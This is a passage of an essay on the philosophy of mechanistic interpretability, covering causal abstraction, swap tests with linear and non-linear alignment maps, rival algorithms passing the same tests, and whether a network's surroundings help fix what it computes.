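To get the right result, we also have to replace the whole rule for $D_2$. The new rule depends only on objects three and four, rather than on all four objects, and gives 1 if those two are the same. Here they differ, so $D_2$ becomes 0 and the output correctly changes to "no match". With this replacement, the two circuits agree for every input. To set the first gate to 0 instead, we would have to give $D_2$ the opposite rule, which gives 1 when objects three and four differ.

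One can defend counting this as implementation. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that such interventions let us completely control the second circuit in the first circuit's terms. We can also set one gate without disturbing another, and the order in which we set two gates doesn't matter. This seems to be enough if we only want to know what would happen to this one device under these changes.

The problem is that the intervention itself performs much of the computation. No part of the second circuit compares only objects three and four until someone adds a rule that does so. In the thirteen-variable network, by contrast, we only copied two numbers from one run to another, and the network's own weights performed the rest of the computation.

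Restricting the maps to rotations would exclude the second circuit. Suppose the source differs from the base only in $D_1$, which is 1 in the source and 0 in the base. The swap must then flip $D_2$, raising it from 0 to 1 or lowering it from 1 to 0. A swap along rotated axes adds the same amount to $D_2$ in both cases, so it can't do both. Whether the second circuit implements the three-gate algorithm therefore depends on which maps we allow. If we allow every reversible map, almost any algorithm can provably pass the test.

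Geiger, Harding and Icard give some evidence that rotations and similar linear maps are enough for language models. They know of no case in which a large language model, after its initial training, stores a variable of this kind in a way that a linear map can't find. But researchers have found such a case in small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size, so several symbols are layered on top of one another like an onion. If the theory allowed only linear maps, we would have to deny that these networks keep track of the symbols' positions, even though they use the positions to repeat the sequence. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore don't want to build in this restriction.

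### Whether this is a theory of computation after all

Causal abstraction doesn't explain what makes a physical system compute at all, which is half of what a theory of computation has to do. Geiger, Harding and Icard deliberately leave "computational model" undefined. They list examples, including Turing machines, Python programs and neural networks, and accept anything similar. Their condition would apply just as well to a toilet cistern. We can describe its float, arm and valve as a causal model and then look for a simpler model that summarises it, but nothing in the mathematics identifies the simpler model as a computation.

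They do address the other half, which computation a system performs, because they define when a system implements an algorithm. Their answer depends on treating computation as a matter of causes, which Piccinini and others reject. It is also incomplete until someone specifies which maps are allowed. Philosophers who think computation requires representation could do this by allowing only changes to states that represent something, but they would then need a theory of representation.

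Researchers can write down an algorithm, learn a rotation and score the swaps without deciding whether the network computes anything. If the three-gate circuit predicts what happens after nearly every swap in the first hidden layer, that is a fact about causes in the network, and Richmond, Chalmers and Piccinini could all accept it. Richmond could describe the result as good evidence for a process model. Concluding that the network therefore *implements* the circuit requires a theory of implementation, because that conclusion depends on which maps count.

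The test also assumes an interpretation of the network's inputs and outputs. The two-input unit with a threshold of 1.5 computes "and" if 1 stands for "true", and "or" if 0 does. Both descriptions are perfect causal abstractions of the unit, each under its own map, so no swap could favour one over the other. Geiger, Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the meaning of the inputs and outputs in advance, according to how people train and use the network. That is reasonable for a network trained to answer "match" or "no match", but the meaning then comes from the network's users, and the test can't confirm it.

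## When rival computations pass the same tests

More than one algorithm may pass a swap test, even when the meaning of a network's inputs and outputs is fixed. Researchers usually test only the few algorithms they have thought of, so they rarely learn how many others would have passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to check a large share of the candidates.

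### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Many formulas compute this function, including "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "only the first input is 1, or only the second is". The formulas have different intermediate values, so a swap test could in principle distinguish them.

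Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task on its own, and then work out what each unit in it does. Others start from an algorithm and search the network's activations for the algorithm's variables, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did for the same–different task. Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies.

They first started from the network and ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 gave perfect answers. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found about 536 such readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from algorithms, testing only the two formulas above, and looked for units that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with a perfect swap score, including some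 for each formula.

Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The number of explanations fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

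### One circuit, read two ways

These numbers are alarming, but it matters how much the explanations really disagree. For another exclusive-or network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. It has two units in its first hidden layer, and the cut-offs in the list show how those units respond:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
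| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | Above 0.693 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | Between 0.230 and 0.693 | 1 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | Below 0.230 | 0 |

Each interpretation sets a cut-off for each unit and counts the unit as on when its activation is above that cut-off. If the first unit's cut-off is −0.003, the unit is on unless both inputs are 1, so it computes "not both". If the cut-off is 0.321, the unit is on only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "neither". The second unit can also compute either function, depending on its cut-off. In one interpretation the first unit computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in another these are swapped. In both interpretations, the later units give 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, which is correct for every input.

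The two units behave alike, since the activation of each falls as the number of 1s rises. If both were described as registering "none, one or two", there would be no reason to give them different jobs, but the search allowed only yes-or-no gates. Some other interpretations in the list differ even less. Two of them assign different gates to a unit in the second layer, but those gates would disagree only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which can't happen.

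Swapping activations between runs could distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose both inputs are 0, and we replace only the first unit's activation with its activation from a run in which one input is 1. If that unit computes "not both", its value is still true and the output should stay at 0. If it computes "neither", its value is now false and the output should become 1. The search for circuit interpretations only checked that the gates fitted the activations on ordinary inputs.

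When the researchers applied swaps to this network, 4 of 56 formulas passed, with 12 placements among them, whereas the other strategy had produced 114,230 interpretations. The four formulas reduce to two if we ignore the difference between storing "both" and storing "not both". One of those two works out the answer and then checks again that at least one input is 1, which can't change the answer. If we drop that check, the only formula left is "at least one, and not both", although either of two units can hold "at least one". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one map between a given network and a given algorithm.

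The huge totals therefore overstate the disagreement, and most of them come from a test that doesn't use swaps. But in the first network, two formulas with different intermediate values both got perfect scores, and renaming the values can't turn one formula into the other.

### Every algorithm for the task

Méloux and colleagues mapped each variable to whole units. The problem gets much worse if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that every algorithm for a task then passes the swap test on every network that meets five conditions:

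- One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so that two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm a place of its own, in the right order, with at least one place to spare in every layer.
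- The network solves the task.

The second condition is easier to meet than it looks. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet it, if we ignore rounding. But the thirteen-variable network that compares pairs of objects doesn't meet it. Its first hidden units are 0 whether the first two objects are both 0 or both 1, so no map can recover the objects from that layer.

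The proof constructs a map in two stages. It first recodes a layer so that every new variable identifies the entire input, then uses a look-up table to convert each variable into the value it is claimed to represent. Suppose a network multiplies 23 by 14, and someone claims that it uses partial products. The variable assigned to the first partial product identifies the input "23 × 14", and the table gives 92 for that input even if the network never calculated 92.

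The second stage deals with swaps. If the source is 31 × 12, the swapped variable holds the serial number of "31 × 12", while the spare variable still holds that of "23 × 14". No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We choose activations that make the network answer 292, as the partial-products algorithm predicts. They could be very close to the activations for 4 × 73, which also equals 292. There are always enough unused activations, because a layer has far more possible states than the list has inputs.

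We can build another map for successive addition in the same way. The network contributes little to either result, because whoever builds the map must work out in advance what the algorithm would output after each swap and then choose activations that produce that output.

This is the argument about the rock in a new form. Putnam grouped the rock's states in whatever way gave the right sequence, and the look-up tables group activations in much the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the new argument even stronger, because it probably applies to every causal theory of implementation that philosophers have proposed. Chalmers required a system to respond correctly in situations that never arise, and to have a separate part for each part of the computation. The constructed map meets both requirements. But the new conclusion is weaker in one respect, because the network must already solve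 the task. The theorem shows that a network that adds does so by every method, but not that it also multiplies.

### Finding an algorithm in an untrained model

The theorem guarantees that these maps exist, but not that anyone can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find some by training small reversible neural networks with gradient descent. On the same–different task, when the maps were rotations, the score for comparing each pair showed the familiar drop in the last hidden layer. With the more powerful reversible networks, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most powerful maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

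They also studied language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text breaks off at "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the name using one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm scored 100% on models of every size before any training. It scored lower on the two smallest models after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had made these models' activations more alike, which made it harder for the map to extract the names.

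These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. A model with random weights has no method for choosing the right name, but its activations still contain the names and their order, and the map learned to choose the right name from these. A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

The score stayed near 50% with every kind of map for the algorithm that tracks only the first object in the same–different task. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain that object's identity, and Sutter and colleagues think a more powerful map would have succeeded.

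### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to go back to rotations and other linear maps, which can't imitate a look-up table. Experiments on the Pythia model with 410 million weights give this some support. The model started to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, while the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are drawn to linear maps because of this result but say they can't formally justify the restriction. The linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, though, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

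The drawback is that some networks store variables in ways that no linear map can separate. The clearest case is the onion-like code in the networks that learned to repeat sequences. As a simpler example with a single number, suppose a network stores the digits 3 and 7 as 3.7, and we want to replace the 7 with the 2 from 5.2. To get 3.2, we have to split each number into a whole part and a fraction, which requires rounding, and rounding isn't a linear operation.

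Language models that represent weekdays on a circle or numbers on a helix are less of a problem for linear maps. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can assign both of the plane's directions to one variable. These cases are evidence only against the idea that each variable has a single direction.

Linear maps can also make an algorithm pass when the network doesn't use it. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen. Suppose one unit is 1 or −1 depending on a feature of the input but has no effect on later layers. A second unit is 0 on every ordinary input, but would change the output if it were anything else. We take a base input where the first unit is −1 and a source input where it is 1, and replace the base's component along the diagonal between the two units with the source's. The base's activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes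 because the second unit is no longer 0, so the diagonal seems to carry the feature, although the network never uses the feature to produce its output.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search for rotations, replied in 2024 that using a normally inactive direction is not inherently wrong, and that people can still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute was really about what an explanation is for.

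*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond inactive directions. When we swap along a rotated axis, we read the source's value and change the base's activations along that same axis. Other linear maps let us read along one direction and write along another. Such a map can connect a direction that separates the inputs by some property to one that shifts the output, even if the network never connects them.

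They first tried this on a rule that no competent model of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). They used a rotation followed by a free linear adjustment of just two of the rotated directions. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, swapping the subject's gender then strongly changed which verb form the model preferred.

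Nobody would propose that rule, so the result is harmless by itself. But the second test used an algorithm that other researchers had proposed for how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. One variable in the algorithm records whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found directions that had the right effect.

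Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed those two directions from the model's activations. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because the model might keep a second copy of the carry elsewhere. They found stronger evidence when they used the same method to make a carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which is not what carrying does. The map, rather than the model, seems to have connected the carry to the answer.

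Allowing only rotations again would rule out this map. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can have the same fault under stricter conditions, so the restriction makes false matches rarer without eliminating them.

### Testing the match on new inputs

A look-up table can't handle an input that isn't in it. Sutter and colleagues' maps scored low on sentences with names that hadn't appeared during the search. We could therefore require an algorithm to also pass tests on inputs that weren't used to find the map.

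Geiger, Harding and Icard favour a reply of this kind, without changing the definition of implementation. They are inclined to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for its task, because for each algorithm some set of changes to the network's activations would make it behave as that algorithm predicts. They use new inputs to judge which of these algorithms gives a good explanation, as in their example of the child who compares shapes and is then shown arrows.

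An algorithm passes only if the network itself gives the algorithm's variables the right values on new inputs, with the map unchanged. There is no reason to expect this if the map's builder invented a variable.

This reply is a substantive answer to the theorem. Suppose a network multiplies by partial products, and somebody has built a map that makes it pass tests for successive addition. That map should fail on numbers the builder didn't include, while a map that picks out the partial products should keep working. We would first have to check that the network can multiply the new numbers, since otherwise a low score might only reflect the network's own errors.

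But it matters what we count as new. The non-linear maps worked on sentences outside their training data, even in models with random weights, as long as the names were familiar. The map that linked gender to verbs also worked on sentences that the researchers had kept back. To expose a false match, we have to change something the map relies on, so we need some idea of what that might be. And exclusive or has only four inputs, so once we have tried them all, there is nothing new to test apart from a little noise.

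### Preferring the simplest account

The maps in the theorem are very complicated, so one option is to choose the algorithm that needs the simplest map. Researchers had a similar argument about how powerful a decoder should be. Some proposed checking how well a decoder could memorise arbitrary labels, and others proposed weighing its complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues report that the argument was never resolved, and the same question now arises for alignment maps.

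The simplicity of an account also depends on both the algorithm and the map. A one-line algorithm may need an enormous map, while the full list of a network's multiplications and additions needs none. Choosing the simplest account overall means deciding how much complexity in the map to accept for a simpler algorithm, and there is no agreed way to do so.

Even a good measure of complexity might not remove the false matches that matter in practice. The map used to find a carry in Llama differs from a rotation only in a two-by-two grid of numbers, so a penalty for complexity would hardly affect it. Méloux and colleagues also object to preferring the simplest *algorithm*. They ask why we should reject an explanation for having one more part than a completely different rival, and report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

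A more modest version seems sound. We can discard steps that never affect the answer, like the repeated check in the exclusive-or formula. We can also run the same search on an untrained version of the network, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did. This identifies maps that are too powerful to be informative, such as the eight-layer maps for Pythia, though it doesn't determine which algorithm is right.

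### Requiring the network to use the variable

Makelov's example and the carry in Llama have the same fault. Researchers can change the answer by changing the variable, but there is little sign that the network uses the variable to produce the answer. We could therefore require that the network use the variable on ordinary inputs, without intervention.

A swap score doesn't establish where a network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a detailed model and a simple one can agree exactly under matching interventions and still leave this open. Méloux and colleagues recommend also accounting for the parts that an explanation leaves out. Someone who says that a unit doesn't matter should show that it has no effect.

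"Use" is hard to define. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a false match as one that joins two directions that operate independently in the network, but they acknowledge that they have no general definition of independence. They offer two signs. One is that the directions concern unrelated things, such as gender and whether a verb is singular or plural. The other is that moving along one direction doesn't affect how far we must move along the other to change the output. They think either sign is generally enough to show independence, but not that either is always necessary.

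Removing a variable is the most direct test of whether the network uses it, but it gives misleading results if the network has a backup. It also won't distinguish every pair of rival computations. In the exclusive-or circuit, the same activations can be read as "not both" or "neither", and the circuit may well use them whichever reading is right.

Some philosophers would appeal to representation to choose between the two readings. If we knew on independent grounds that a unit represents "neither", we could rule out the other reading. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this possibility but note that it would have to rest on something other than interventions.

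### Settling for prediction and control

Perhaps we don't need to choose between rival algorithms. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might accept any that let us predict and control the network, much as physicists can describe the same moving bodies with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations. The two sets of equations seem to imply different things about what is fundamental, but they give identical predictions.

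We clearly don't need to choose between some rivals. For example, no experiment could show that a unit stores "both" rather than "not both", and we lose nothing by leaving the question open. Leaving it open is less convincing for the maps in the theorem. They give us perfect control over the network, but to make it answer 292 we must already know that the algorithm's answer is 292. Anyone who can set a network's activations at will can make it produce any output, whether or not they interpret those activations as partial products.

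Many of the other rivals also make different predictions and agree only on the test that somebody ran. The two readings of the exclusive-or circuit, for example, predict different outputs when we swap one unit. If Llama depended on the carry that the map found, removing it should have made many of the model's sums wrong. So people who ask only for prediction and control can still reject many explanations if they test more than one kind of intervention.

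How many rival computations researchers should reject depends on what they plan to do. The false carry works well enough for making Llama answer 81 instead of 91, but it gives the wrong answer about which parts of the model they can delete without harming its arithmetic.

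## What the network's inside does not settle

Even if researchers had rejected every false algorithm for a network, and swaps, removals and new inputs all supported the remaining one, they could still disagree about what the network computes. The same working parts can fit two different computations equally well, which philosophers call computational indeterminacy. For example, the two-input unit computes "and" or "or" depending on whether 1 stands for "true". Externalists think that facts outside a system help determine which computation it performs, while internalists think that the facts inside it are enough.

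### A gate with three voltage levels

In that unit, people can disagree only about what 1 and 0 stand for. In other systems, they can also disagree about which physical states to count as the same. Harbecke and Shagrir's *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* discusses a gate that Shagrir devised in 2001. Its two inputs and one output can each be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (5 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

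An engineer who describes this as an ordinary logic gate has only two symbols for three levels, so they must group the middle level with either the low or the high one.

| Inputs | Output | If middle counts as low | If middle counts as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | 1 | 1 |
| One high, one low | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| Both low | Low | 0 | 0 |

The third column is "and", and the fourth is "or". The inputs can also be at the middle level. Both readings hold for all nine input combinations if the engineer counts the inputs the same way as the output.

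In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish indeterminacy in how we group a device's states from indeterminacy in how we interpret the groups. The second kind affects arithmetic as well as logic. If we take each number $x$ in an adding device to stand for $2^x$, the device multiplies, because 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules worked this way. Language models allow a similar choice because they turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. A layer that adds 0.7 to a word's score also roughly doubles that word's odds against any other.

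Fresco, Copeland and Wolf point out in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that some functions stay the same when their labels are swapped. If we swap "true" and "false" at both the input and the output, "not" is still "not". But swapping only the output labels turns "not" into a function that copies its input. In a network, people can change one labelling convention without the other, because the inputs may be pixels and the outputs the names of animals.

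### One output read with two thresholds

The same thing happens with a network whose output lies on a scale. Imagine a fire alarm with a smoke sensor and a heat sensor, each of which sends 1 when it detects something and 0 otherwise. A network with a single unit combines them:

$$y = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,h$$

The output $y$ is 0 if neither sensor detects anything, 0.5 if one does, and 1 if both do. A separate program sounds the siren when $y$ exceeds a threshold. In a restaurant kitchen, where steam and smoke are common, the owner sets the threshold to 0.75, so the siren sounds only if there is both smoke and heat. In a hotel bedroom the threshold is 0.25, so either one sets off the siren. The kitchen's alarm computes "and" and the hotel's computes "or", although the two networks have the same weights and would respond identically to every swap.

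The obvious answer is that the network computes neither and just averages its inputs. Papayannopoulos and colleagues attribute a similar view of Shagrir's gate to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst, namely that it computes the function from three levels to three levels.

Harbecke and Shagrir object that if the finest description is always the right one, almost no two systems compute the same thing. They imagine a perfect copy of a person's brain, except that one neuron has three stable states instead of two. On this view, the two brains would perform different computations, however little the extra state mattered. The same problem arises when researchers compare artificial networks. An alarm with a weight of 0.4999 instead of 0.5 would compute a different function, even though the difference would never show in a kitchen or hotel. To say that two networks both add on circles, researchers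 have to ignore much larger differences than this.

We could also count the threshold as part of the network, which would make the kitchen's network and the hotel's differ inside. That settles this case, but the same question can come up about whatever the siren is connected to. Harbecke and Shagrir describe a gate that raises a robot arm in proportion to its output voltage. People may count the same modest rise as no movement or as a little movement.

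### Whether context fixes the computation or only selects it

Another possibility is that the alarm computes all of these functions at once. Chalmers accepts that a system can perform several computations and doesn't see this as a problem. Harbecke and Shagrir reply that scientists and everybody else are more selective about which computations they attribute to a system. We say that a cashier is adding, not that she is also subtracting. Accepting every such computation would also make too many things compute. A tap fed by two pipes would compute "or", because water comes out if it comes in through either pipe.

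They conclude that a system's context helps to fix what it computes, and that the relevant context can extend far beyond the system. Their example is a marshaller who directs aircraft on the ground. He raises one arm when he hears a beep in one ear and both arms when he hears a beep in each. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only if both arms are up, so he computes "and". On an aircraft carrier, one raised arm means that a wheel is not properly out, and helicopter pilots take off again if they see one arm or two, so he computes "or". Piccinini had suggested that we need to look only as far as a nervous system's sense organs and muscles, but that would not be enough here, because the beeps and arm movements are the same in both places.

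But Harbecke and Shagrir don't think we need to know the physical route by which the context affects the system. If the marshaller sat in the control tower and operated a robot with raised arms on the runway, he would still be computing the same function.

Mechanists reply that context only determines which of several computations is relevant. Piccinini wrote in 2008 that we have to look outside a mechanism to know which of the computations it implements is explanatory in a given context. On this view, the marshaller implements both gates wherever he works, and the airport only determines which one is relevant.

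The two sides agree that the marshaller's inside is compatible with "and" and "or", and that we have to look at the pilots to choose between them. They disagree about whether to say that he also computes the other one. That matters for a definition of computing, but makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether the hotel's siren will sound for smoke alone, which depends on the threshold either way. The mechanist is right that context can choose only among the computations the inside supports. For example, no way of reading the alarm's output could make it detect smoke regardless of heat, because smoke alone and heat alone both give 0.5.

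Shagrir goes further and says that the deciding facts are about what the states represent. Egan rejects this in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She argues that how a gate responds to a given voltage is a fact about its inside, and that the outside facts that matter are ordinary causal ones, such as which voltages reach it. The fire alarm example mostly supports her, since we can find out when the siren sounds without a theory of representation. Causal facts don't determine whether we should describe the kitchen's alarm as sounding when there is smoke *and* heat, or as staying silent when smoke *or* heat is absent, but we don't need to choose, because both descriptions specify the same behaviour.

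### A circuit that changes its job

So far, we have used the outside world only to choose between descriptions of a fixed structure. Richmond thinks the computational structure itself depends on the environment. He uses "computational structure" to mean the parts of a system's causal structure that belong in a good computational model of it, and he argues that the system's inside doesn't determine which parts those are.

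He begins with a toy visual system. Input A responds to violet light, and input B to infrared. The output unit fires if its total input is above 0:

$$\text{total} = \frac{A}{2} - B$$

The animal's cornea blocks infrared, so B is always 0 and the unit fires whenever A is active. Richmond describes it as computing a threshold function of A alone, $f(A)$. The animal's descendants then evolve a cornea that lets infrared through. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.6, the total is now −0.2 and the unit stays off. With the old cornea, the total would have been 0.4 and the unit would have fired. The unit now computes $f(A/2 - B)$, although nothing behind the cornea has changed.

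Richmond bases his case on colour vision rather than on an invented animal, which nobody studies and we can describe however we like. Most people have three types of cone cell, called S, M and L, which are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths. Circuits behind the cones compare their responses, and one comparison, L − M, helps us tell red from green. Our distant ancestors had only two types of cone. A mutation later produced a third, which seems to have added a dimension to colour vision immediately, without any relevant change to the circuits.

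Two experiments support this. Gerald Jacobs and colleagues (2007) gave mice a gene for an additional light-sensitive pigment, and females with both the old and the new version of the gene could distinguish colours that other mice couldn't. Those mice had grown up with the pigment, so their brains might have adapted to it. Mancuso and colleagues (2009) therefore provide better evidence. They used a virus to add a pigment to the eyes of adult male squirrel monkeys, which normally have only two types of cone. The monkeys gained the new colour vision about as soon as enough cones contained the pigment, which most researchers consider too soon for the circuits to have rewired.

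Before the treatment, a circuit that now computes L − M could only have been subtracting M from M. Richmond knows of no researcher who describes it that way. One group suggests the circuit originally detected shapes by comparing the centre of a small patch of the image with its surroundings. Another suggests it already served colour vision by computing M − S, and that the new cones split this into two computations, M − (S + L) and L − (S + M). Both groups think the wiring stayed the same and describe the computation as having changed.

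An internalist could point out that the animal did change internally, in its cones. Richmond replies that this doesn't explain why the change matters. The number of cone types can't be the reason, because many women have four or five and still seem to perform the usual three-cone computations. A new pattern of activity in the circuit can't be the reason alone, because the pattern changes whenever an animal closes its eyes. The change might matter because the animal can now tell more colours apart, but that is a fact about how it responds to light from its surroundings.

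The monkeys are an imperfect example because the experimenters altered the animals, not their environment. An artificial network can provide a cleaner one. Picture files usually give each pixel three numbers, for red, green and blue, which are equal if the pixel is grey. Suppose engineers train a network only on grey pictures, and one of its units subtracts green from red. The unit outputs 0 for every training picture. If the network is then shown colour photographs, the unit responds differently to tomatoes and leaves, although none of the network's weights have changed.

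This is a problem for the proposal that an algorithm should include only variables that a network uses on ordinary inputs, because somebody has to decide which inputs are ordinary. Removing the unit changes nothing on grey pictures, so we would leave it out, but removing it may change the answer on colour photographs. Makelov and colleagues' silent unit, which never came on but would have changed the output if it had, is in the same position as input B behind the old cornea.

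### The internalist's best answer

The internalist can answer that the unit was computing red minus green all along, and the result happened to be 0. Likewise, the toy visual system always computed $f(A/2 - B)$, and the old cornea kept B at 0. This description refers only to the circuit, and it predicts what the circuit will do behind either cornea.

Richmond replies that, for the brain, we would then have to say that our ancestors computed M − M, which isn't how cognitive scientists use the word "compute". That reply is weaker for an artificial network, because anyone can read "red minus green" from the weights, and a researcher who leaves it out because the training pictures were grey will make bad predictions about colour photographs.

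Richmond's own view is closer to this answer than it first appears. He distinguishes narrow externalism, where a system's computational structure depends on its current environment, from broad externalism, where it also depends on other environments that the system might occupy or that interest researchers. He finds the broad version more plausible because a good theory should predict responses to any stimulus without needing a new computational structure for each one. On the broad version, a network still performs the same computation when we move it from grey pictures to colour ones.

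They disagree about how many inputs count. If the internalist means every possible input, a short description of how an image network recognises boats is unlikely to hold, because most possible inputs are meaningless static. The full list of multiplications and additions holds for all of them, but we already had that list. If the internalist means only the inputs that matter, the description depends on the environment, which determines which ones matter. The internalist therefore seems to be right about a network's arithmetic, but the shorter algorithms that researchers look for depend on a range of inputs that the weights don't specify.

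### How the system came about

The environment also matters to a system's history, including what the system evolved or was designed to do. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko uses the example of a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gets hot, and proposes that it works like a radiator. The model fits up to a point, since both give off heat when they receive electricity. But somebody designed the bulb to give light, which is why it has thin wires inside glass. She makes the same objection to researchers who train a network on a human capacity and then treat the network as a model of how the brain produces that capacity. If the capacity is a side effect of something else, a network that engineers optimised for it alone will probably work differently from the brain. She thinks chess is an example, because brains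 didn't evolve to play it.

A capacity can also be too narrow. A network that has learned only to tell zebras from tigers might call everything black and white a zebra. People can't rely on color alone, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

Elber-Dorozko thinks a system's origin is evidence about which computation it performs, but not part of what it is to perform that computation. Two systems with different histories can work in the same way. But she thinks a system's origin can be strong evidence. Even if a model predicted 99% of a brain's activity, we wouldn't believe the brain was calculating the position of Mars relative to Neptune.

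Her argument also applies to language models, which learn arithmetic mainly as a side effect of learning to predict text. Llama-3.1-8B counts in tens, but nothing would lead a network trained only to calculate with weekdays to do so. Someone who analyzed such a network and assumed that Llama worked the same way would repeat the mistake about the light bulb.

However, origin narrows the choice without settling it. Chughtai and colleagues' networks often used different matrices even when only their random starting weights differed.

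Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, propose that when a system's states can be grouped in several ways, the system's function in a wider setting determines which grouping is correct. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, raises the objection that nothing may have the function of *computing*, because we define a computation without mentioning what the system is made of, but whether something serves a biological purpose depends on its physical properties. This problem looks smaller for a trained network, because training responds only to numbers and would adjust the weights in the same way whatever the chip was made of.

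### What people know about a network's surroundings

Four outside facts could help to fix what a network computes. In the fire alarm, they settle different things:

| Outside fact | What it settles for the alarm | How well people can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the inputs | Whether a 1 from the heat sensor means "hot" or "normal" | Exactly, from the program that prepares the inputs |
| Labels and thresholds on the output | Whether the alarm computes "and" or "or" | Exactly for each user, but users can differ |
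| Data distribution | Whether 0.5 is a good estimate of the chance of a fire | Exactly for the training data, if somebody kept them; only partly for later use |
| Training objective | Whether the output is meant as an estimate at all | Exactly, because it is a formula |

The encoding matters. If an electrician installed a heat sensor that sends 1 when the temperature is normal, the kitchen's siren would sound for smoke without heat. Similarly, a language model receives numbers that stand for pieces of text, and we can't tell from its weights alone which number stands for which piece.

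For the last two rows, suppose that the engineers trained the alarm on past records. In those records, there was never a fire when neither sensor had detected anything, always a fire when both had, and a fire half the time when only one had. If training minimizes the average squared error, it produces exactly the weights of 0.5, and the output is the chance of a fire. In a bakery where the ovens set off the heat sensor every morning, the network would do the same arithmetic, but its output of 0.5 would be far too high an estimate of that chance.

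Biologists rarely know any of these facts about a brain so precisely. Richmond recommends that researchers examine the data from a network's training, testing and use, and suggests that externalism would explain why networks are hard to interpret even when we can read every weight. Externalism can be only part of the explanation, because Nanda and colleagues knew the encoding, labels, data and objective exactly and still had to work out that their network added numbers using rotations around circles.

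The outside facts can also conflict. The alarm's engineers trained it to estimate the chance of a fire, but the hotel uses it to compute "or". Such reuse is common. Yamins and his colleagues, for example, trained their image network on one set of categories and tested it on another. Reuse saves engineers work, and Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains may also save resources by using one structure for several tasks.

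Language models are a harder case. Suppose a shop uses one to sort customers' reviews. It gives the model a review, compares the scores for "good" and "bad" as the next word, and takes the higher-scoring word as the verdict. One review begins, "If you enjoy burnt toast, this toaster is". The model gives "good" the higher score, which is probably how the customer's sentence continues. That answer is correct by the training objective but wrong by the shop's standard.

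Theories of purpose give different answers in such cases. Piccinini defines a system's functions by what it contributes now, which favours the shop's use of the model to sort reviews. A theory that defines functions by history favours text prediction. Elber-Dorozko treats origin only as evidence, so her position lets us consider both the current use and the training history. The shop decides what counts as a wrong verdict, and the training objective helps explain how the model reached it. We can't use a swap test to decide which standard to apply, because the same activations produce the same scores whether or not anybody is sorting reviews.
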